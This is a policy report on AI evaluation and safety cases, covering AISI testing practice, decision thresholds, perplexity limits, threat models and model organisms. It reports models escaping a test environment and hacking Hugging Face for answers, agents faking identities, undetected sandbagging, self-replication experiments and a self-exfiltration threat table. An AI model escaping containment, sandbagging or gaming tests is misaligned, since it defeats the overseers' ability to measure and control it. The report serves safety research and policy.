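AISI now requires testers to justify internet access, which was previously the default. It is adding to its cyber ranges the finer network controls that its other evaluations already had. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test, and extra checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. AISI is looking for similar behaviour in its past evaluations, and it planned an independent review by METR.

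Restricting an agent's internet access makes a test less realistic. An institute can store the necessary tools inside the test network, but an agent that can reach only a few approved sites may do worse than one working for a real attacker. Institutes should usually accept this loss of realism and report it with the score, because the people an agent might target have not agreed to take part in the test.

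Other testers face the same problem. OpenAI disclosed a separate incident involving a configuration mistake by the testing company Irregular, and said it would bring together national institutes, independent evaluators and other developers to discuss safer testing.

### What the international network has agreed

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has existed since November 2024. The EU is a member, and the UK is the coordinator for 2026. UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which the members agreed after a meeting in San Diego in 2025:

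1. Decide what an evaluation is for before designing or running it.
2. Describe the methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
3. Choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use, and set up the test to match.
4. Check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short.
5. Report each evaluation separately.
6. Make the main findings clear to people who aren't specialists.
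7. Include estimates of uncertainty and make the test conditions realistic.
8. Consider how the system performs in different languages and cultures.

These principles are sensible but general, and they don't bind the members. The US centre, which belongs to the Network, has stopped publishing its assessments despite the agreement on openness.

The members left five questions open, and some have since published their own answers:

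| Open question | Answers from individual members |
|---|---|
| Should every test start from an account of how harm could occur? | The EU AI Office's safety unit has written about the risks that tests address |
| What should evaluators do first when resources are short? | France starts with the decision at stake and uses quick tests first |
| What should evaluators share? | Canada favours openness, except for material that would help attackers or spoil the test |
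| How flexible should report templates be? | Canada finds templates useful but wants them to allow for different kinds of test |
| How should evaluators test whole AI systems, including the software around a model? | Singapore recommends realistic test environments and measures of how a system reaches its result |

The Network completed its first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document covers existing tests that software can mark. It gives detailed advice on choosing and running these tests, but does not cover interpreting their results or building new ones. It also excludes safeguard tests, tests of models' tendencies, uplift studies and most of the special problems of testing agents.

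A new institute can therefore use the guidance to run a standard question set properly, but will find little in it about the tests that matter most for serious harm. The Network plans to work on agents next. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. If testers check only whether the agent made the right booking, they can miss a serious mistake made along the way.

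## Turning test results into a government decision

The Network's guidance explains how to run a test but not what a government should do with the result. A government can use a score to support anything from a line in a minister's briefing to a ban on releasing a model, and it needs better evidence for stronger actions.

### Five uses of a result

| Use | What the evidence has to show | Cost of a mistake |
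|---|---|---|
| Informing ministers | Roughly what models can do and how fast that is changing | Low, because the next briefing can correct it |
| Warning defenders | Attackers may soon gain an ability | Wasted effort, or neglect of other threats |
| Asking a developer for fixes | A weakness that the developer can reproduce | Some engineering time |
| Setting purchasing rules | How well and how safely a product does the department's own work | A worse or dearer product for the government, and a lost sale for the supplier |
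| Blocking a release | A serious danger that the model's safeguards don't contain | High whether the government blocks a safe model or allows a dangerous one |

Imprecise scores are good enough for a briefing. If success on a set of hacking tasks rises from 5% to 40% in a year, a minister needs to know, even if each figure could be off by several points. A request to fix a safeguard may need no statistics, since one working bypass is enough to justify it.

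A government can use purchasing rules to require a test without passing a new law, because it is the customer. These rules don't bind developers that don't want government contracts. Only a block on a model's release applies to every developer, and it requires legal powers that the UK and US institutes lack.

### How long defenders have to prepare

A warning is more useful to defenders if it includes an estimate of how much time they have. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* provides one. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so its developer can't monitor users, block dangerous requests or withdraw it. When an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, attackers get the same ability without those protections.

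AISI gave models 70 narrow cyber tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. On The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company's network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model that was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

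Each open model matched the same closed models when AISI raised the token limit to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, so the low limit does not seem to have distorted the comparison. The true lag may be shorter than estimated, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. Price won't deter attackers, since a run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

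Defenders have less time than these figures suggest, because the lag is counted from the closed model's release. If an institute takes two months to test that model and issue a warning, a four-month lag leaves defenders two months. Attackers who can bypass the closed model's safeguards can use it as soon as it comes out.

The lag is also an average of past experience. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. Adding 4 to 7 months suggests that open models would match them between August and November 2026, but AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. This uncertainty is tolerable in a warning, because the advice to fix known weaknesses quickly is sound whichever month is right.

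### What a pass is worth

Blocking or allowing a release requires a judgement about one particular model, and a test result can't supply that by itself. Suppose 10% of new models are over some danger threshold. A test catches 80% of those and correctly clears 95% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models:

| | Over the threshold | Under the threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test raises an alarm | 80 | 45 | 125 |
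| Model passes | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A model that passes the test has a 2.3% chance (20 in 875) of being over the threshold. A model that fails has a 64% chance, so more than a third of the failures are false alarms.

If the testers did a poor job of elicitation and caught only half of the dangerous models, fifty would pass along with the same 855 safe ones, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous would rise to 5.5%. The report to the minister would look the same in both cases, so the minister should ask how hard the testers tried as well as what the model scored.

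Nobody knows the true values for a frontier model. The 10% has to be estimated from the scores of similar models, from trends or from expert judgement. An institute can partly measure the catch rate by asking a developer to train a model to hide an ability, then checking whether the institute's testers find it. OpenAI's monitors failed when its researchers told GPT-6 Astra to underperform, so the rate for deliberate sandbagging may be low.

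### The costs of a missed danger and a false alarm

Whether 2.3% is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose releasing a dangerous model would do 20 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, and we count the harm of blocking a safe model as 1, the expected harm is 20p from releasing the model and 1 − p from blocking it. These are equal when p is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The government should therefore allow the model if the chance is 2.3% and block it if the chance is 5.5%, so careless elicitation would lead it to allow a model it should have blocked.

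If a missed danger were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off would be about 1%, and even a pass on the better test would not justify a release. The test would have to catch about 92% of dangerous models for a pass to be enough.

A missed danger is especially serious in an open-weight model, because no one can recall the model after its release. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that such a release therefore needs more foresight. The developer of a closed model can tighten its safeguards or take it offline if someone notices the problem in time.

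False alarms also do harm. They delay useful products and deprive defenders of a tool they could have used before attackers had an equivalent. A company that stops alone can fall behind its rivals. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". Repeated false alarms would make ministers less likely to act on a real one.

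ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that delays would do less to help China take the lead than many people fear. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back releases for longer, Chinese developers would have less to copy. The argument is plausible for short delays to public releases but weaker for a limit on the research itself, which ChinaTalk concedes would reduce the United States' lead.

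A government can reduce the harm from false alarms by responding in steps. If a model sets off an alarm, the government could delay its release while testers repeat the tests with better tools, or allow a limited release to vetted users. Banning a model after one alarm would be a mistake, since more than a third of the alarms in the example are false.

### Arguing that a model is unable to do harm

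A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. According to the AI Security Institute, it needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recounts that the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. In such industries, people keep revising a safety case until the system goes out of use.

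An inability case argues that a model is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing, even with no safeguards. Companies and governments already rely on this argument, usually without spelling it out, whenever they treat a low score as a reason not to worry. Goemans and colleagues, some of whom worked at AISI, wrote a template for the cyber version:

1. The top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
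2. Developers break that risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One is a technically minded non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. They concentrate on the easiest scenarios, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
3. They choose test tasks that stand in for each scenario, and set a pass mark using the unaided performance of people at different skill levels. In this scenario, the model must not lift the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
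4. They report the scores, with evidence that the testers made a serious attempt to get the model's best performance.

The template also lists how each step could fail. A developer in a hurry to release a model has a reason to choose tasks that the model fails. A hostile state may be able to train the model on a private collection of software flaws, which the testers can't do. For kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues admit that harm might come too fast for these measures, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

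Setting the argument out like this shows an official which claims to question. It can also make a case look stronger than it is, because the template treats every claim as either true or false. If a case rests on five independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to claims in future, but they preferred to express the threshold for overall risk in words because, they argue, nobody can yet calculate that risk reliably enough to set a numerical one.

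### Why inability cases weaken

An inability case is strongest when a model fails even the easy tasks by a wide margin. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* says that confidence in the case should fall as scores approach the threshold. Small errors then start to matter, such as a pass mark set slightly too high or a prompt that lowers the model's score by a few points.

Better models also raise the starting probability that a new model is over the threshold. If half of all new models were over it instead of 10%, the test in the example would pass 100 dangerous models and 475 safe ones. A passing model would then have a 17% chance of being dangerous, even though the test's error rates hadn't changed.

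Some of the template's assumptions are weaker now than when it was written. In November 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that frontier models were capable of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), and they expected fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) to expose a model that did. By 2026, Astra could underperform undetected when told to. Fine-tuning may still help, but outside testers often can't do it on a closed model.

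Once a model can do the dangerous task, its developer needs a different argument. It might argue that safeguards stop people from misusing the model, or that the model behaves well even when it could do harm. Both arguments are harder to test. A safeguards case also still depends partly on inability, since the developer would have to show, as AISI notes, that the model can't cause harm on purpose. Governments should therefore ask for the next argument while the inability case still holds, because a developer that starts work on it after the model crosses the threshold will be under pressure to release the model before the argument is ready.

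### Perplexity as a limit

A government or a group of companies could set a limit on the measure in advance and forbid models that cross it, instead of only using the measure to inform a decision. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed doing this with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it wasn't trained on. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity. They also call it pretraining loss because they measure it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives values on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began solving major open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token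 a probability of 37%, and the third model 47%.

Pachocki favors perplexity because benchmarks saturate and have to be replaced, while researchers have tracked perplexity since the early GPT models. He expects new and unpredictable abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring models. On 30 November OpenAI adopted the idea as a company proposal, with perplexity "used alongside other evaluations".

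Pachocki acknowledged four problems with perplexity. Companies use different data, so their scores aren't comparable. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It doesn't reflect progress made after pretraining. Nobody knows how low it can go, and near that minimum a tiny change could mean a large gain in ability.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as a limit. The main one is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and get rewards for success. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on the reply, gives figures that compare OpenAI's models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities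 Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach models to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals.

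These examples come from a period when perplexity was an unusually poor measure of progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has improved quickly since GPT-5.3. Perplexity may therefore track recent progress better than it did in 2024 and 2025. But if pretraining hit a limit, most progress would again come from the later stages that perplexity misses.

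### How a company could game the limit

A limit also changes the behaviour of the people it applies to. Companies normally want their models to predict text as well as possible. Under a limit, they would benefit from a model that looked worse at prediction than it was.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a company could evade a perplexity limit. The company could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The formula for perplexity averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token. This model would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so one such token in the test text would make its perplexity infinite. The model would then appear incapable and comply with any limit. Auditors would spot this trick, but they might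 not spot subtler ones, or agree on whether an unusual way of splitting text into tokens counts as cheating. They would need to read the training code and data, and try to train the hidden ability back into the model.

Larsen and colleagues raise another problem, which would arise even if companies were honest. Researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit stopped companies from using them. If someone lifted or broke the limit, or stole the methods, AI models' abilities could jump. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because a delay gives people more time and they could improve a flawed standard later. They would prefer a version that also restricts research into better training methods.

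Limits on training compute have already run into similar problems. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found that models trained with about a tenth of the compute could match larger ones on a science test by using 1.6 million tokens at inference instead of about 111,000. The gains levelled off, so a compute limit would still have restrained ability, but less than it appeared to. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A rule that applied only above that level would have missed them.

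Kaplan would combine several measures: ability scores taken after all training is finished, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, auditors inside companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. This covers more of the danger, but ability scores can also be gamed. Once a high score can stop a release, a company benefits if its tests fail to bring out the model's full ability, and a model with the goal of being released benefits from deliberately scoring low (sandbagging).

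Perplexity would work better as a trigger for closer inspection than as the limit. A company can measure it before the later stages of training, which gives testers early notice. A misleading value would then lead to some unnecessary testing instead of a wrongly blocked model. OpenAI and Anthropic would both be subject to any limit, so neither should choose the measure.

### What the rules require

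Laws and agreements already use evaluations in several of these ways. Their status in early December 2026 was:

| Rule | Status | Role of evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act is law, and signing the code is voluntary | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them. Those that sign the code set risk levels in advance and judge whether the risk is acceptable before release |
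| US executive order of June 2026 | In force, but developers choose whether to take part | A classified benchmark decides which models the government asks to see early |
| White House Accord | Six companies signed in September, voluntarily | Outside evaluators check whether each company's controls work |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release |
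| MONITOR Act | Bill, not law | An advanced model would need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, not law | A regulator would set up evaluations and could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

The Accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an oversight committee on its board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both get good reports after tests of very different difficulty. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since told developers to hire their auditors by 31 December. That leaves little time to agree on what the auditors should test.

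Trump has called this approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Some states have gone further. According to Tam's summary of the new rules, *United States*, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

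The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the federal bills that deals directly with the pace of development. It would let the US centre require companies to keep the growth of their models' abilities, or the resources that go into them, within set limits. Those limits would be based on measurements, with all the problems that perplexity has as a measure. The bill's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately.

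Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that any binding law will be hard to enact, partly because Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry. Developers are also lobbying over the details. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in October could make it harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release.

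Whatever law passes should not name a particular benchmark or score. SWE-bench Verified's own creator abandoned it less than two years after introducing it as a new standard. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which is nearly as long. A law can instead specify the danger and who judges it, and leave the regulator to choose the tests and publish its reasons when it changes them.

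## Tracing how a system not yet built could cause harm

A law that names a danger and leaves the tests to a regulator still needs an account of how that danger would arise. Nobody knows what a system that doesn't exist yet will be able to do, how people will use and guard it, or what the world around it will be like. These unknowns are separate. A model that is excellent at finding software flaws does little harm if only vetted defenders can use it, and even less if most organisations fix flaws within a day. The same model could do a lot of damage if anyone could download it for free and repairs took months.

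Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quote a formula from an earlier framework that keeps the unknowns apart:

chance of harm = chance the ability exists × chance someone misuses it if it exists × chance of harm if they do

Suppose the three chances are 50%, 10% and 20%, which multiply to 1%. If tests then showed that the ability certainly exists, the estimate would rise to 2%. If instead the developer made the model free to download and the chance of misuse rose from 10% to 50%, the estimate would rise to 5%. Better benchmarks only help estimate the chance that the ability exists, which isn't always the one that affects the result most.

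### Writing down the steps

A threat model describes the steps between an AI system's ability and the harm it could cause. The term can confuse people who work in computer security, where it usually covers threats to a system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that in AI policy it sometimes means threats from the system to everyone else. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that "threat" implies somebody who means harm, and some AI risks involve no such person. A threat model can therefore start with an actor, such as a criminal gang, or with a cause, such as a training error that gives a model a goal its developer didn't intend.

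This example, invented for illustration, concerns a future model that copies itself beyond its developer's control:

| Step | What the model needs | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| It tries to copy itself | A reason, such as an attacker's instruction or a goal it picked up in training | Training, and monitoring of its actions |
| It gets its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Access to the files, or skill at breaking in | Security controls and limits on outgoing data |
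| It obtains computers to run on | Money and a way past identity checks, or skill at hacking | Identity checks and well-defended machines |
| It installs a working copy | Skill at running large models on unfamiliar machines | A shortage of suitable hardware |
| The copy keeps running | Ways to pay its costs and avoid notice | Companies that look for it and shut it down |

The table ends before any damage, so a full threat model would also cover what the copies do next.

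For misuse, Murray and colleagues start by combining types of attacker, target and attack. Their lists for cyber-attacks gave 560 combinations. They drop the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military systems, and keep a few without precedent. For each remaining scenario, they estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They first make these estimates for attackers without AI, so they can see what a model adds.

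Deciding how finely to divide the steps is hard. Narrow steps are easier to match to a test, and they show where an attacker is most likely to get stuck. But an expert who estimates how often hackers get into a network can draw on experience of every way in. If the threat model lists only three ways, the estimate leaves out any others. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing when further division would add more error than it removes. They also leave out steps that are useful to the attacker but not necessary.

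### Multiplying the chances

Suppose each of the five steps in the table has a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If each step has an 80% chance, it is about 33%. Sensible experts could easily disagree about whether a step nobody has seen is 50% or 80% likely, and that disagreement changes the answer about tenfold.

The steps on a path to harm are seldom independent, because the same general ability helps with most of them. For example, a model good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report that draws on a workshop with 22 experts. The report says most current risk models assume independence anyway.

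Treating the steps as independent can seriously underestimate the risk. Suppose an attack requires five steps, and the future model is equally likely to be strong, with an 80% chance of success at each step, or weak, with a 20% chance. Each step has a 50% chance on average, so if the steps were independent, the chance that all five succeed would be about 3%. It is actually about 16%, because a model that manages one step can probably manage the others. Dependence can also lower the chance of success. For example, a noisy break-in may succeed but alert the defenders, which makes the next step harder.

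Adding the correlations to the calculation takes a lot of work, because each pair of steps that might be related adds another number to guess. Five steps have ten pairs and ten steps have 45, which is a good reason to keep threat models short.

The number of attempts matters too. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have about a 46% chance of producing at least one success. A model that only made attacks cheaper could therefore be dangerous, because attackers could try more often, even if each attempt were no more likely to work.

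Some developers' rules could miss this kind of gradual help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a threshold based on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. A model that raised an attacker's chance from 50% to 80% at each of five steps would make success at all five about ten times as likely, without being indispensable at any of them. The review also criticises Meta for not identifying the individual steps in its scenarios precisely enough, which leaves nobody outside the company able to check for gradual help.

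A total that could be wrong by a factor of ten is a poor basis for declaring a system safe, but it is more useful for comparing barriers. If a barrier cuts the probability of one independent step from 80% to 20%, it cuts the total by three quarters, whatever the other numbers are. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about whole risk models, which may give different estimates of the expected damage but still show that the same protection would help most.

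### Turning steps into tests

Evaluators can test some steps on the path to harm today by measuring precursor capabilities, which are skills that a dangerous ability requires and that appear before it. The AI Security Institute's autonomy tests include general precursors, along with simplified versions of AI research and self-replication.

The self-replication tests come from RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025. Its 20 evaluations fall into four groups that match the last four rows of the table: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy, and keeping it running. Some tasks require a model to pass financial services' identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud company.

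On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. AISI judged at the time that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions, and it had no evidence of any model trying to do so without being asked.

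Later tests covered more of the chain. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) examined the first row of the table, whether a model tries to copy itself at all. The researchers gave agents ordinary jobs in a realistic replica of a company's computer system, such as keeping a service running under changing demand, and tracked whether they decided to make copies of themselves. An extra copy can be a sensible response to high demand, so the number of copies and where they end up are more informative than whether an agent made one.

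In May 2026 Palisade Research tested hacking and copying together, whereas earlier experiments had given the agent access to the target computer. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, an agent broke into a test machine and installed a working copy of its own weights, and the copy then did the same to another machine. Claude Opus 4.6 broke in and installed a model in 81% of attempts, but that model was Qwen3.5, whose weights it already had. The experiment therefore left out extracting the weights from the developer's systems, which is a very important step for closed models but not a barrier for open-weight ones.

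Murray and colleagues suggest a way to connect scores like these to a threat model before the system exists. For each step in the threat model, they pick about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. Experts then estimate how likely an attacker would be to complete the step with a model that could solve every task up to a given one. When a new model arrives, evaluators run the benchmark and look up the matching estimate. This saves time, but the estimate still depends on the experts' guesses about models they have never used.

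### Parts and wholes

A model can score well on every component and still be unable to complete the chain. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on each of two early stages and 30% on each of two late ones. Its average success rate is 60%, but if the stages are independent, it would complete all four only 7% of the time. Component tests also start each task without errors from earlier ones. In a real attempt, the model would have to deal with its earlier mistakes and, as AISI points out, stay undetected throughout.

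Evaluators can check how much this matters by testing a whole sequence of steps. One of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) cyber ranges has nine stages. In 2025, models increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but rarely completed the other two. The gap between completing single stages and completing a whole attack then narrowed quickly. According to AISI, in spring 2026 GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations from start to finish.

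A model that fails a test of one step toward causing harm isn't necessarily safe. RepliBench tests whether a model can buy computing power and pass identity checks, but Palisade's agents got their computers by hacking, so they needed neither money nor identity documents. A model that failed every identity check could have done the same. A person could also do the step that the model can't.

It makes sense to use component tests as an early warning, then pay for tests of the whole chain once component scores are high. An institute that waits for success on the whole chain before acting may have very little time left.

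### Models built with a known fault

Precursor tests are of little use for studying a property that current models may not have, such as a long-term goal that a model hides from its developer. Researchers can instead train a model to have the property and then study that model. They call such models "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people. *AuditBench* (2026) lists earlier examples, including models that change their behaviour when a trigger appears, underperform on purpose or tamper with their own rewards.

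Because the builders know what is wrong with the model, they can measure how well other people find it. *AuditBench* describes an earlier study in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, but a study of an ordinary model couldn't have produced even this much evidence, because nobody would have known the right answer.

Purpose-built models can also show whether a proposed remedy works. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested a method of penalising a model for responding inconsistently. The method suppressed some implanted faults, such as exploiting loopholes to earn rewards, but made others, such as flattering the user, worse. A developer that tested its model only before this training could miss the change.

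The way researchers implant the fault can distort what they learn. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reviewed 11 earlier projects. All had checked that the model showed the intended behaviour, but none had fully measured whether it could still hold a normal conversation. Wang and colleagues then examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden decision rule. Their scores were 86% of the original model's for conversation and 47% for how natural their reasoning looked. A gentler training method repaired much of the damage.

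The damage affected how well the detection tools worked. One tool, which translates a model's internal activity into words, tended to work better on models that had kept more of their general ability, so tests on badly damaged models could make it look worse than it is. Tests can also overstate a tool's ability, because narrow training sometimes leaves obvious traces of the implanted behaviour inside the model, and a tool that finds those traces might miss a fault that arose naturally.

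Even a well-made test model shows only that a fault is possible and what it might look like, not how likely ordinary training is to produce it. A tool that detects the fault in a small model may also fail on a much more capable one that is better at hiding it.

### Safety cases written in advance

In August 2024, the UK AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* announced a plan to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed. It acknowledged that nobody could yet write a full case for such models because too much of the necessary research had not been done. The sketches assume that the system could do serious harm, unlike inability cases for present models.

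Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagined an agent slightly better than people at AI research, working inside the company that made it. They feared that it would sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. In their design, one copy answers questions but can't run code. Another runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, after which the developers reset the centre. The developers train the system through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judge decides who wins. Their case rests on four claims:

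1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong or dishonest answers only rarely.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. At that error rate, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Writing the argument out shows which evidence is missing. The first claim needs proof that the system didn't deliberately avoid good strategies during training, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get that proof. They conclude that a strong argument of this kind isn't currently possible, though they are hopeful about further research.

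The fourth claim depends partly on the sealed data centre. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*. The sketch describes a different environment, but the incident is a good reason to require separate evidence that the seal would hold.

AI models have also come closer to the imagined system. Buhl and colleagues considered tasks that would take people five to 15 days. On METR's newest tests, recent models can finish some tasks that take people about a working week, though they still do poorly on research judgement.

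*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by specialists in safety engineering and law, criticises AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. Aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout development, and test flights only confirm that safety. A safety case sketched before the system is built could meet this criticism, because developers can still change how they train and house the system. But the sketch's details are guesses, and much of its argument won't apply if developers build something quite different.

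### What reactors and gene splicing can teach

Engineers in other fields have long estimated the risk of disasters they had never seen. According to Jackson and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure.

A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to its causes. Suppose a reactor core melts only if the coolant escapes and the backup cooling fails, and the backup fails if either its pump or its power supply does. If coolant escapes once in 1,000 years, and the pump and the power supply each fail one time in 100 when needed, the backup fails about 2% of the time, so the core melts about twice in 100,000 years. An event tree starts with an event such as a broken pipe and works forwards, following what happens if each safeguard works or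 fails.

Both methods are useful for setting out the argument in an AI threat model, but the numbers are much harder to transfer. Engineers can test a pump thousands of times, and its design stays the same. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that safety cases in aviation and nuclear power rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, all of which modern AI lacks. Unlike a pump, an attacker also looks for ways around the safeguards, and an AI agent might too.

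No one can check the results against experience either. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the AI catastrophes that concern governments haven't happened, and the estimates are meant to prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks, such as varying each uncertain number to see how much the result changes. These checks can show that an estimate is fragile, but a stable estimate could still be wrong.

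The early rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, are a closer match in one way, because scientists adopted them before they knew whether the danger was real. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments. Participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed the following year on how to resume them, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that required stricter containment for experiments that seemed riskier. It relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated.

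Governments could copy the principle of starting with strict containment and loosening it as evidence comes in. But much of the early genetic research depended on public money, so funders could set conditions. AI companies mostly raise their own money. Biologists could also work with weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. AI models have no established equivalent, and a model will run on any suitable computer that has the files.

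### Routes that nobody listed

A threat model can only include the routes to harm its builders thought of. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current estimates may therefore be lower bounds on the risk. Such estimates are good enough for deciding which known route to block first, but they can't justify a claim that the total risk is acceptable.

Two incidents in 2026 show how this can happen. In one, agents invented identities to get malicious code approved, behaviour AISI said it had never seen before. In the other, a model escaped at OpenAI. This was less of a surprise, since AISI had released a benchmark in March that tests whether agents can break out of a sealed test environment. Katie Moussouris, who runs a computer security company, told CBS News that the model was trying to pass a cybersecurity test and decided the easiest way was to steal the answers from Hugging Face.

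One reply to the objection is to search more systematically for routes to harm. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has assessors work through the features of a system instead of starting from well-known scenarios. They trace what each feature could lead to, then work backwards from possible harms to the features that would allow them. Assessors should find more routes this way, but they can find too many to study, and they cannot know when the list is complete.

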